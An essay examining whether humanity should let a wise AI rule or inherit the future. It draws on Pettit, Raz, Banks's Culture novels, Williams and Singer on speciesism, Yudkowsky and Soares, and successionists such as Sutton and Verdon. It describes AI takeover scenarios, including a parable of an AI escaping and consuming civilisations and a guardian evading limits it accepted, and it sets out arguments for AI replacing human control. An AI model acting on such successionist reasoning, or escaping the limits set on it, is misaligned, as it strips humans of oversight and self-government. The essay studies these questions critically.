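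A larger limitation of the non-domination argument is that it does not favour human rulers as such. Pettit thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control of it equally. Someone living under a human dictator is already dominated, so she would be no less free and much better off if the guardian replaced the dictator. The argument supports shared self-government, which many people do not have now.

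### Making one's own history

In some of the experiments on control, people seemed to value having had a hand in a result. The authorship argument says they are right to value it:

1. A life is better, other things being equal, if the person living it shapes it by her own choices.
2. In the same way, a people's history is better if those who live it make it.
3. Under the guardian, people would not make the choices that shape their history.
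4. So their history would lack something valuable, even if everyone were happy.

The first premise has many defenders. The philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Suppose one woman tries medicine, hates it and becomes a carpenter, while the guardian steers another into carpentry at eighteen with some well-timed advice. The second woman may make better tables and enjoy her work just as much, but the first has done more to shape her own life. Nyholm mentions a related view from Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten capabilities that a good and dignified life requires, each valuable in itself. One is control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics as well as working and owning property, so it gives some support to the second premise too.

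The main objection to the second premise is that most people have never had a say in history. A medieval peasant had no influence on the Crusades, and a voter today has one vote among millions, so an AI guardian would take away something that almost nobody has had. It might also give people more control over their own lives by ending hunger and drudgery, which limit a person's choices far more than a distant government does.

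One reply is that people make history without directing it. English speakers, for example, made their language without planning it. This is true, but the guardian could leave language, music and family life alone, so people would still make history in this sense.

A better reply is that if people have been left out, the remedy is to include them. In 1900 women in most countries had never voted in a national election, but that was no argument against letting them vote. The guardian would make everyone's exclusion permanent. But part of what was wrong with excluding women was the insult of letting men vote and not them. Under the guardian nobody would vote, so people would lose a very small share in collective decisions without that insult. Many people do value such a share, as their pride in the eradication of smallpox suggests, since few of them vaccinated anyone. The second premise is true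 only if this pride responds to something valuable and is not just a pleasant feeling. The first premise is much more secure because it does not depend on whether the pride is justified.

### Who may hand over the future?

Both of these arguments concern life under the guardian. The legitimacy argument also asks who put it in charge:

1. Authority over humanity's future belongs to everyone together.
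2. Nobody may give away what belongs to everyone unless everyone has authorised it.
3. No company, government or generation has that authorisation.
4. So nobody may put the guardian in charge, however well it would rule.

A financial adviser may not take over your savings just because she would invest them better. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing more than other people is enough to give someone the right to rule them. Rost sees the same distinction between expertise and authority in a 2016 decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed a program's predictions of reoffending to inform criminal sentences but not to determine them.

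*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) asks on what basis AI companies believe they have democratic authority to pursue such a disruptive technology. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 133,000 signatories by Rost's count, also treats public support as a requirement separate from safety.

The obvious objection is that the second premise is too strong. No government has everyone's consent, and hardly anyone alive agreed to the constitution they live under. If authority requires unanimous consent, human governments lack authority too. If a majority is enough, a world referendum could put the guardian in charge. Raz's theory of authority might not even require a vote. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, and the guardian would be very good at giving such directives.

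A defender of the argument can drop unanimity and object instead that the handover would be irrevocable. Later generations could not remove the guardian their ancestors had voted for, although they could amend an ordinary constitution. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals. If a superintelligent agent shaped political decisions, authorisation would become unconditional because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment. People would then defer blindly and lose some of the self-respect that comes from seeing themselves as a source of valid claims.

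Rost adds that Raz's test requires people to be able to assess the authority's record. He distinguishes two reasons why they might not understand an AI ruler. Its reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people can't inspect it with the tools they have, though better tools could solve this. Or it may be incomprehensible, meaning that no human mind could follow it even with full access. If the guardian flooded a valley for incomprehensible reasons, it could not explain them to the villagers who lost their homes.

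Existing institutions such as central banks also have information that the public lacks, but they publish minutes, answer questions from legislators and get new leaders through political appointments. These checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to answer to a committee. Rost argues that under a superintelligent authority these checks would all fail together, because each depends on people's ability to judge the authority's performance.

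We have assumed that people have evidence that AI rules well, and this answers part of this worry. A passenger can reasonably trust a pilot without knowing how to fly. But the passenger chose to board, and the airline can dismiss the pilot.

### Could people dismiss the guardian?

If the guardian promised to step down whenever a majority asked it to, this would remove much of the objection from legitimacy, and it seems to weaken the objection from domination too. Rost discusses the Roman precedent of Cincinnatus, who was made dictator in 458 BC for at most six months. He dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned.

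But Cincinnatus lived among people who could punish him if he stayed in power. The guardian would be able to overcome the limit it accepted. Democracies also depend on armed people choosing to obey, but a general who plans a coup needs thousands of others to join in, while the guardian would need no one's help.

People would be freer if they could impose a limit on the guardian that it could not escape. This raises the question of whether controlling the guardian would be wrong.

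Nyholm thinks the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. Control over a tool is merely useful, and more of it is not always better. A self-driving car that obeyed every spoken order would stop in the middle of a motorway if a passenger told it to. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself. The Stoics saw it as part of virtue, and Kant thought it could seem part of a person's inner worth. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

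An AI system might belong in any of these categories. If it pursues goals that people have given it, they may be acting through it, and controlling it is then a form of self-control. A person who loses control of a system he is using resembles a drunk driver who loses control of his car. Groups can exercise this self-control too, and a military unit that keeps its AI weapons under control shows a kind of virtue.

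Complete control over an AI system is much more troubling if the system is a person or resembles one. Nyholm's "new control problem" asks when complete control is unambiguously good. It leads to a dilemma, because it may be unsafe to lose control of a humanlike machine and wrong to keep it. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he worries mainly about what controlling them would symbolise. He recommends not giving robots a human form without a very strong reason, and thinks it would be especially bad to control a robot copy of somebody else.

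One reply is that people want considerable control, but nobody wants complete control. Even a jealous partner does not want to decide how often the other person blinks. Considerable control over another person is often acceptable. The head of a research project may insist that the team meets its goals, and a parent may make a child do homework. Each role has limits. For example, an employer has no business interfering with an employee's religion. On this view, controlling a humanlike robot may be no worse than managing an employee, but that depends on how similar their positions are. Employees receive wages and can resign, whereas a robot's makers might design it never to want to leave.

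The reply works better for a ruler. Voters who can remove a prime minister do not treat her as a slave, because they control only whether she holds office. People could keep the same power over the guardian without controlling what it thinks or what it does after leaving office. But if dismissing the guardian meant deleting it, and the guardian was a person, dismissal would be more like execution than losing an election.

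### Life in the Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a society much like the guardian's. According to Banks's *A few notes on The Culture*, the Culture began about nine thousand years ago as a loose federation of ships and habitats from seven or eight humanoid species, which wanted independence from states and companies. AI systems called Minds now govern the worlds where its citizens live. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes most of these worlds as vast rings orbiting stars.

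Nobody in the Culture, the AI-run society in Iain M. Banks's novels, has to work, and people usually live for more than three centuries. According to Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the Culture does not need a criminal justice system, because a "slap drone" supervises anyone who commits a serious enough crime, with or without their consent. Citizens did vote on a major war, but *The Culture*, an encyclopaedia article on the series, notes that characters in many of the books wonder how much of this democracy is a sham, and that few humans take part in high-level decisions.

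Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the novels "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Boucher and McAvan (2026), who quote him in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, object that the books make a society beyond politics seem normal and risk bypassing democratic agency.

We can compare the Culture with a poorer world in which people govern themselves through fair elections. Most do dull work and die at around seventy, and one child in thirty dies before age five.

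The instrumental argument supports the Culture, but accepting it means valuing self-government only for its results. The argument would apply just as strongly if the Minds never asked anyone's opinion, provided that people's lives went equally well.

According to the non-domination argument, the Culture's citizens are not free, although they can leave and the guardian's subjects on Earth could not. The argument favours the elected world overall only if freedom outweighs almost everything else, including the lives of the children who die in that world. Someone who gives freedom less weight can choose the Culture and still regret the loss of freedom. The argument would give no reason to prefer the poorer world if a dictator ran it.

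Authorship favours the Culture in personal life and the elected world in collective decisions. A citizen of the Culture can spend centuries travelling, studying and changing her body, so she has far more say over her own life than a factory worker does. But she has little part in the major decisions of her time. Anyone who prefers the elected world for this reason accepts the deaths of children for the sake of a shared history in which most of their parents have only a tiny part.

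Under the legitimacy argument, the choice between the worlds depends on how each began and whether people can still change it. If the Culture's founders joined freely and their descendants can leave, it may be acceptable. If a company built the Minds and put them in charge without asking anyone, creating the Culture was wrong, however happy its citizens are. People might therefore have to refuse a paradise because nobody had the right to offer it. The argument also applies to the Culture's secret interference in other societies. Banks told the magazine Strange Horizons that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove that it was generally doing the right thing, even when it interfered without permission. On Estlund's view, proof of good results would not give it the right to interfere.

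On Nyholm's account, it would be wrong for the poorer world, with its elected government, to get rich by building Minds like Banks's and keeping them under complete control, because the Minds are persons. That world might have to either stay poor or share power with the Minds it built. The account doesn't settle which of the two worlds is better.

Some people would reject the Culture without any of these arguments. The main character of *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, fights for the Culture's enemies because he hates the idea of machines ruling living beings. His attitude is closer to loyalty, which Bernard Williams defended with a story about benevolent aliens.

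The Culture is probably the better choice because people live so much better there. The arguments from freedom, authorship and legitimacy identify a real loss, but none shows that it outweighs the deaths of so many children. These arguments matter more when the two worlds are closer in how well people live. If the elected world could cure its children and was only somewhat less rich, self-government might well be worth the difference.

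If it matters that people govern themselves, a wise guardian would know this too, and would let them do so wherever it would do little harm. The guardian might hand most decisions back and step in only to prevent disasters. People would again shape much of their own future, and each generation might even vote to approve the arrangement. Pettit would still object that the guardian could take all those decisions back.

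## Is preferring human rule a loyalty or a prejudice?

The objections to rule by a wise AI based on freedom, authorship and legitimacy also apply to many human rulers. Some people would still prefer the human rulers simply because they are human. Critics call this speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* describes as something of a founding statement for the modern animal rights movement.

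### Singer's charge

Singer compares speciesism with racism and sexism, because most people give extra weight to the interests of their own species, as a racist does to those of his own race. He thinks a difference in treatment has to rest on something about the lives themselves, and he accepts that some lives are more valuable than others. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), he told Tyler Cowen that a fulfilling human life plausibly contains more happiness than a cow's.

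In the case of killing, Singer thinks the relevant qualities are self-awareness, rationality, a moral sense and autonomy, and that all or some combination of these make a being a person. He thinks people should check for them case by case. A newborn baby lacks them, so it is not yet a person in this sense, but an intelligent alien would be. An AI system that had them, and could be happy or suffer, would also have a strong claim to moral concern. Singer agreed with Cowen that the language models of 2023 felt nothing and did not count morally.

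### Williams's answer

The British philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Singer in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, and thought there was no cosmic scale on which they could rank high or low. He argued that things matter only from some point of view, and ours is the only one we have. The fact that children matter more to us is therefore enough reason to save a child before a dog, even if children don't matter more to the universe.

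A racist could say that white people matter more to him, so Williams looked at how racists have actually defended themselves. Few of them thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason for anything. When they had to justify denying black people the vote, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and convenient. But we usually treat "it's a human being" as reason enough, without a further one behind it. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how clever they are. Williams could not see how the fact that humans write books and other animals don't bears on which of them we may eat.

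Williams conceded that this difference does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. A critic could say it is a prejudice so deep that people can't invent excuses for it. So he asked why self-awareness and rationality should matter morally if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value human beings. If they matter because a world that contains them is better, the argument again relies on a cosmic scale of value, one that conveniently favours qualities most of us have.

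As a utilitarian, Singer judges actions by how much happiness and suffering they produce, so he would say that what ultimately matters is how well or badly lives go for those who live them. Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally, to correct our bias towards those close to us. Williams thought anyone who took in all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. He thought concern for animals was a human feeling, as the word "humane" suggests, and that people could extend it outwards from their own lives without needing such an observer.

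### Aliens who mean well

No other species on Earth can argue with us, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. Williams imagined alien visitors who could argue back. He observed that films make such cases easy, because hostile aliens are usually slimy or metallic and friendly ones are furry. In one of his harder cases, the aliens are kind and would like to live very close to us, but their faces seethe with what look like worms.

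In another scenario, the aliens are reasonably good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture makes a society unstable, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Unlike the benevolent AI guardian, they intend to change what people are like.

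Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters might use a slogan such as "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists defend Basque identity. They would be appealing to loyalty to their species, which is an ethical idea whether or not they are right to follow it. Williams's main claim is that we already have this idea and act on it when we hear about the burning building. We have never needed to state it because no other creature could appeal to *its* species in reply.

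The collaborators might appeal to principles that any rational being could accept, but Williams pointed out that these might only tell humans and aliens to leave each other alone. If the two have to live together, the principles might support the aliens' plan, but they might also support something worse. The aliens, though wise and fair-minded, might decide that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who objected could not be sure that his objection was not just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought that "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

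### Singer and Savulescu reply

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes a 2009 reply in which Singer said he would be on the side that does what is right, even in the fantastic case where this meant removing our species. When Cowen said he didn't know any utilitarian who would side with aliens against humans, Singer said that he would. Singer first assumed that the aliens were wise and gave full weight to human interests, but he still took their side when Cowen supposed they were merely happier than humans. He said that loyalty is fine for a football team, but that everything is at stake in this choice.

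Singer's position is consistent, so Williams's story does not refute it. But Singer's answer depends on the aliens' calculations being right. He also told Cowen that people who can't be confident in their calculations should sometimes follow ordinary moral rules instead. If a superintelligence proposed to remove humanity, nobody could easily check its calculations. Singer could therefore refuse any such proposal that people are likely to hear, for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

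In a reply to Williams that Grau quotes, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that species membership is morally arbitrary because it consists only of a genetic structure or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we probably wouldn't mind much, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, and that people would still count their silicon neighbours as human.

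Savulescu also points out that a racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuses. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices actually work. That is a fair reading, but the objection still weakens Williams's argument somewhat, because a racist who stopped making excuses would be no less racist. Favouring humans is therefore not justified just because people do it without any further reason, and Williams needs his other argument, that Singer's alternative has no firmer foundation.

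Singer and Savulescu object that Williams's observer notices only suffering. An observer who also took in the world's happiness might not want to destroy the world. Grau thinks no amount of joy could make up for the torment. He compares the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required the torture of one child. Perhaps nobody could stay sane in the observer's position, but that doesn't show that distant suffering matters less.

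Other philosophers think the critics have misread Williams. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) defends him against Savulescu. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), Cora Diamond says that Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan misunderstood the essay, and she connects it with Williams's wider criticism of moral theory. Her best-known example, which Grau borrows, is that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no self-awareness and cannot suffer, so such qualities don't explain why we treat it with respect.

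Grau doubts that argument will ever settle the dispute. McMahan thinks we may have reason to want carnivorous species to die out, if that could be brought about with little sacrifice, while Williams thought the idea of policing nature was crazy. When a theory has strange implications for how we should act, some philosophers revise their practices to fit it, and others take the implications as evidence against it.

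### What loyalty permits

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) suggest that loyalty to humans can justify only a little partiality. They imagine a burning building with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a kind alien with all the capacities of a person in another. They think a rescuer who can save only one must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they think the rescuer may plausibly choose the human. They suggest that this partiality can be justified by the cultural and biological history humans share, in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. But it applies only after we have met our stronger duties to persons of every kind.

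Even someone who gives loyalty more weight than this has no excuse for cruelty. A man may save his brother from drowning before he saves two strangers, but he may not rob the strangers to pay his brother's debts. Williams himself warned that group loyalty often comes with violence and with lies about outsiders, and he thought critics of speciesism were often right about particular ways we treat animals. Grau finds the case for vegetarianism compelling and says a nonhuman animal could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

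Resisting the managerial aliens is easier to justify because they want to rule us. The comparison with the Basques also limits what the resisters can claim, since a Basque separatist's wish for Basques to govern themselves gives them no right to govern Madrid. Similarly, loyalty to humanity may support human self-government, but human control over the future could include control over nonhuman minds and over planets where no human has ever lived. Justifying that much control requires another argument. If some of those minds were persons, they could also appeal to loyalty to their own kind.

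Loyalty also does not always favour the better ruler. If the choice were between a cruel human dictator and the managerial aliens, loyalty to the species would count in the dictator's favour, although many of the people in his prisons would surely prefer the aliens. Williams showed that this loyalty is a coherent ethical idea, but not that it outweighs every other consideration.

### Newcomers of our own making

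Williams's aliens arrive whether we want them or not, but people decide whether to build AI systems. This strengthens the case for refusing AI systems power, since a couple with no spare room may decide not to have a child. But it also gives people responsibilities towards what they build. Parents cannot neglect a child on the grounds that they need not have had one. If people built a machine that could suffer, they would be responsible for its suffering in a way that they are not responsible for an alien's.

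AI systems also learn from human writing, which makes it less clear who "we" are. Pugh and colleagues base their partiality on a history that humans share only with one another. A language model has no part in the biological history, but it gets many of its abilities from the written record of the cultural history. The model did not help to develop those abilities, but neither did a newborn baby. On their account, a system trained on our books might therefore have some small claim to our partiality, provided that it was a person.

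Grau's everyday idea of a human being could also expand to include some machines. His silicon neighbours count as human because they have grown up, worked and mourned alongside everyone else, and nobody noticed a difference. Present AI systems have done none of this. But a machine that had lived with a family for thirty years might seem like one of us to that family and like an outsider to the people next door. Loyalty to humanity could not settle their disagreement, because they would be disagreeing about who is part of humanity.

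Williams also assumed that collaborators would need arguments that both humans and aliens could accept. A machine that has read most of what humans have written could draw on any human tradition, and could argue for resistance as easily as for collaboration. But it may not be moved by the arguments it produces. People may overlook this, since Timothy Treadwell mistook bears for friends, and chatbots give their users much more encouragement to see them as friends than the bears gave him.

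### The fear without the loyalty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject species loyalty but still oppose handing the future to AI. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they address the charge of speciesism that Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made against Elon Musk. They say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they would regard a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans as dystopian.

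They call this outlook cosmopolitan, and think it is why people should not let the first superintelligence take over. They argue that most possible minds would not care whether other kinds of mind existed. If one gained control of the future, it would use the available resources for its own ends, and nobody else would get to build anything. They compare this with the paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society that gives power to the intolerant soon stops being tolerant. An AI might also feel nothing, in which case even its success would benefit no one.

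Soares illustrates this with a parable. Some engineers reassure one another that their AI will value complexity. It escapes, burns humans and young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since the puppets look vaguely human and no two make the same sounds. But nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has taken itself apart to make more shows.

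The weakest step is the one from a claim about most possible minds to a claim about the minds people will actually build. Developers do not pick a mind at random, and training on human writing might pass on some human tolerance. The parable suggests how training could instead pass on the outward form of human life without anything that made it valuable. The parable is not evidence that this will happen, but the engineers in it are taking the risk without evidence that it won't.

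A cosmopolitan must also ask how tolerant humans are. Singer told Cowen that he has become less confident that people will eventually treat animals well, because there has been so little progress since *Animal Liberation* appeared. If humans filled the galaxy with factory farms, other minds would have little reason to be glad humans had stayed in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares would not want that future either. Their case for keeping control depends on people being more likely, given time, than a hastily built AI to make room for others.

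The cosmopolitan objection is a version of the instrumental argument that counts more kinds of lives. Like loyalty, it opposes an AI ruler that is indifferent to everyone else. Most of the objection would disappear if there were good evidence that the AI valued every kind of mind, including human minds, but Williams's resisters would still fight.

### Is human supremacy itself a danger?

Some critics think putting humans first is the greater danger. Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, defines human supremacy as the view that public policy should systematically favour human interests over others. The term comes from animal rights and environmental activism and deliberately recalls white supremacy. His main example is the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wrote in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots should be servants people own. Bryson later apologised for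 that framing. In earlier work with a colleague, she had warned that people who identify with machines may come to value them at the expense of other humans. Estrada doubts that caring about machines necessarily means caring less about people.

Estrada objects to classifying agents by type and then ranking the types, because institutions have so often done this to people. He cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who observed that for most of history society did not recognise most humans as persons. A government can put "humanity" in the title of its AI policy while its police use facial recognition against people who have little power to object. Estrada does not say that robots suffer as enslaved people did, and he is not trying to liberate them.

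The comparison with white supremacy fails for any machine that has no interests. A hospital does not oppress its ventilators by putting its patients first. Estrada resists making everything depend on suffering and notes that environmentalists value soil and water, which feel nothing. But someone who poisons a river wrongs the people and animals that depend on it, and perhaps destroys something valuable, without oppressing the river.

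His concern about people is more persuasive. Studies by Xu and colleagues suggest that fear of robots makes people keener on hierarchy and less willing to help outsiders. If so, a campaign to defend humanity could make some humans less safe.

But the category "human" also protects people. It includes babies and patients with advanced dementia without a test, whereas Singer's criteria for being a person leave many of them out. Grau quotes Savulescu as accepting that smarter people have more of a right to live on one version of the view that personhood is what matters. Anyone who shares Estrada's dislike of ranking agents by type should be at least as worried about ranking some humans above others.

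## Why do some writers want AI to inherit the future?

Estrada asks people to stop ranking humans above machines. Successionists go further and think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the main shaper of the future. Some expect people to survive in a world that AI runs, while others would accept human extinction. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes drinks after a symposium on the subject, where a researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

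Successionists rely on four main arguments, and a person can accept one without the others.

### AI as offspring

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" and expected them to be "ourselves in more potent form". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a grander version of this idea, in which human genes have "finally outsmarted themselves" by creating the minds that will replace us. Richard Sutton, a prominent researcher in reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose to see such machines as offspring and be proud of them, or decide that they are "not us" and be horrified.

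Some writers argue that good parents are glad when their children outgrow them and go their own way, and that AI systems are our children in the relevant sense, because we made them and they learned from us. They conclude that we should be glad if AI systems inherit the world.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough. Nazis were human, yet people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazis. Good parents try to raise children who are honest and refuse to do harm, without planning their careers, and Patel suggested a similar aim for AI. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach. But he agreed that any change should be voluntary, a large concession because most people would probably refuse.

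The comparison with children is also weak. Children have roughly the same needs and feelings as their parents without anyone designing them that way, but a company training an AI system cannot count on the system sharing ours. Sutton says that kinship with machines is a matter of choice, but that gives nobody a reason to choose it. Calling something your child also doesn't mean you owe it an inheritance.

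### Minds worth more than ours

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his interview series, he describes its subject as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In his talk he suggested that consciousness, with the moral value it makes possible, may be the rarest thing in the universe. Humanity currently carries consciousness forward, but he thinks that if AI could carry it much further, and have joys and forms of value that humans cannot imagine, we should consider letting it.

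The premise that some minds could have more valuable lives than ours is hard to dismiss. Most people think a human life contains more of value than a mouse's, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if no possible life could contain more than ours. But, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, a very capable machine might feel nothing, and if such machines replaced us, what makes our lives valuable would be lost.

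The argument also has to show that beings with more valuable lives have a right to replace those with less valuable ones. A cheerful man has no right to take his gloomy neighbour's house just because he would enjoy it more. If the universe has room for both humans and superior minds, the argument supports creating those minds, but not getting rid of anyone.

Samuel objects, much as Williams did, that value is always value to someone, so nobody can rank species from a cosmic point of view. Her objection works against anyone who claims to judge from that point of view. But a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it, so her premise does not show that we may ignore its interests.

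A more careful version concerns who should make decisions rather than who should exist. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to manage very rapid technological change. The blogger compares three futures. In the best, civilisation follows the correct moral theory, if there is one. In the second, it follows a compromise among reasonable theories. In the third, it follows no particular theory, much as now, which the blogger expects if humans stay in charge. The blogger guesses that the second future has less than a tenth of the value of the best, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second.

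If the best future is worth 1,000 units, the human one is therefore worth less than 10. If handing over control had a 2% chance of producing the best future and otherwise produced nothing of value, it would be worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units on average, more than twice as much as keeping control. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend this gamble, but the result depends heavily on the guesses. For someone who thinks the human future would be half as good as the best, the chance of success would have to exceed 50% to make handing over control the better choice, even if failure were no worse than nothing.

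The low figure for humans is based partly on how much moral theories disagree. One theory might favour filling space with vast numbers of barely happy beings, which another might count as a loss. If only one theory is right and the stakes are this large, a civilisation that follows the wrong one wastes nearly all the value it could have created. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people seldom ask what would do the most good and often don't do it when they know. This is true of most people, but it isn't evidence that a machine would find the right theory.

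### The direction of the universe

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He cites physics research on how matter arranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings and disperse it, with life as one result. He concludes that the universe favours futures in which matter captures ever more energy. He wants people to help this process along by developing AI quickly, and says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

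Sutton reaches a similar conclusion without the thermodynamics. He gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

Sutton infers that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he urges people to embrace this change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

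These steps closely resemble the second-species argument, which Ngo presented as a reason to worry. Patel accepted all four and still wanted to steer the result. Showing that something will happen doesn't show that it should. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors still have good reason to treat patients. Physics doesn't show what should happen either, because a forest fire also turns stored energy into heat. If physics guaranteed the outcome, there would be little need for e/acc to help, and if it doesn't, people need some other reason to help.

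The outcome is also less certain than Sutton thinks. Governments that disagreed about how to run the world still acted together to save the ozone layer. Banning a technology that could bring wealth and military power would be much harder, but not impossible.

Sutton also argues from modesty. He asks how much control one species on one planet should have over the future, and points out that most people have no say over atom bombs or even their own governments. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way you want, because people who want different futures will then fight. He would rather people focus on their own families and goals. But releasing a superintelligence would also impose a future on everyone else, and more thoroughly than any politician could.

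### Page's quarrel with Musk

According to Samuel, Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015. Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. The quarrel is famous, but a short report of a private argument is weak evidence of exactly what Page believed.

His charge extends Singer's argument about animals. If species does not matter in itself, what a mind is made of shouldn't matter either. Some AI systems may be able to think, feel and want things as people do. Refusing them power merely because they are not human would then be bigotry. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has similarly argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

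Even if all this is true, it supports equality rather than succession. White South Africans had to share power when apartheid ended, but they didn't have to be replaced. A principle that gives equal weight to every mind also protects human minds. People can also oppose an AI takeover without any loyalty to their species, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

Even equal rights for digital minds could end human control without a revolution. Bentham's Bulldog proposes giving them economic and political rights, and they might become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. The proposal fits the liberal tradition of extending rights to those who lack them, but no earlier group of new voters could quickly copy itself. If a company could run a million copies of one mind, whoever paid to run them might decide elections.

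### A good successor or whichever comes

Many opponents of AI takeover could accept some kind of succession in the distant future, for example if people became much wiser, thought for centuries and freely decided to let other minds take the lead. That would be very different from letting the first sufficiently powerful AI take over.

Bentham's Bulldog is nearer to the first position, but sets several conditions for handing over most critical decisions to an AI. There should be strong evidence that the AI is not secretly scheming. It should be good at philosophy, willing to revise its values and otherwise stable in what it wants. It should also be vastly more intelligent than people and have done well in a less important job, such as running a company. People should then consult it on major decisions for a period before giving it control. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a deal in which humans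 keep the nearby part of space and superior minds use the rest.

Verdon wants to move fast, which leaves little time for such tests. Sutton grants that succession could go badly but has less faith in attempts to steer it.

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that whatever succession is coming will be good. Most of their arguments cannot support the larger claim. If the machines that replace us feel nothing, their lives cannot be more valuable than ours, and opposing them cannot be bigotry. They could still count as our offspring for anyone who thinks that learning from human writing is enough, and Verdon's argument from physics would also still apply if they used plenty of energy.

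One of Kulveit's readers made a better case for accepting a doubtful successor. People may eventually discover easy ways to destroy themselves, with or without AI. A powerful AI would at least be good at preserving itself, and might preserve us as well. The choice would then be between a solar system with machines in it and one with no intelligence at all. The argument holds only if human extinction is very likely without AI and the machines are worth having. The reader doubted that the disaster would take centuries longer without AI, but even a few decades' delay would let people choose the machines more carefully.

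Another reader thought Kulveit had conceded too much by allowing that a wiser humanity might hand the future over to AI. This reader guessed that even if humans became as clever as they could be, most would not want their descendants to dwindle while AI prospered.

### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but his main subject is why people adopt it. He draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce its errors. When two of a person's beliefs lead to conflicting predictions, the person feels uncomfortable. If many people share the discomfort, an idea that relieves it can spread whether or not it is true. Nobody has to plan this, because people recombine old ideas and a few of the combinations catch on while most die out.

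In Kulveit's account, work on AI creates five such tensions, and an engineer at an AI company might feel all of them. She knows the argument that people may be unable to control minds much more powerful than their own, but she also wants to be the hero of her own story. She is sad that machines may soon surpass her at what she is proudest of. She dreads the thought of a catastrophe. She doesn't want to be on the losing side of history. And everything she has learned about progress has led her to believe that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings about AI.

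Someone who builds AI but worries about its risks would find it most soothing to believe that she is a hero, that history is on her side and that the future will be good. She could get some of this comfort by deciding that the risk is small, or that it is better for good people to build AI first. Kulveit considers successionism, the view that AI should inherit the future, a less common but unsurprising solution.

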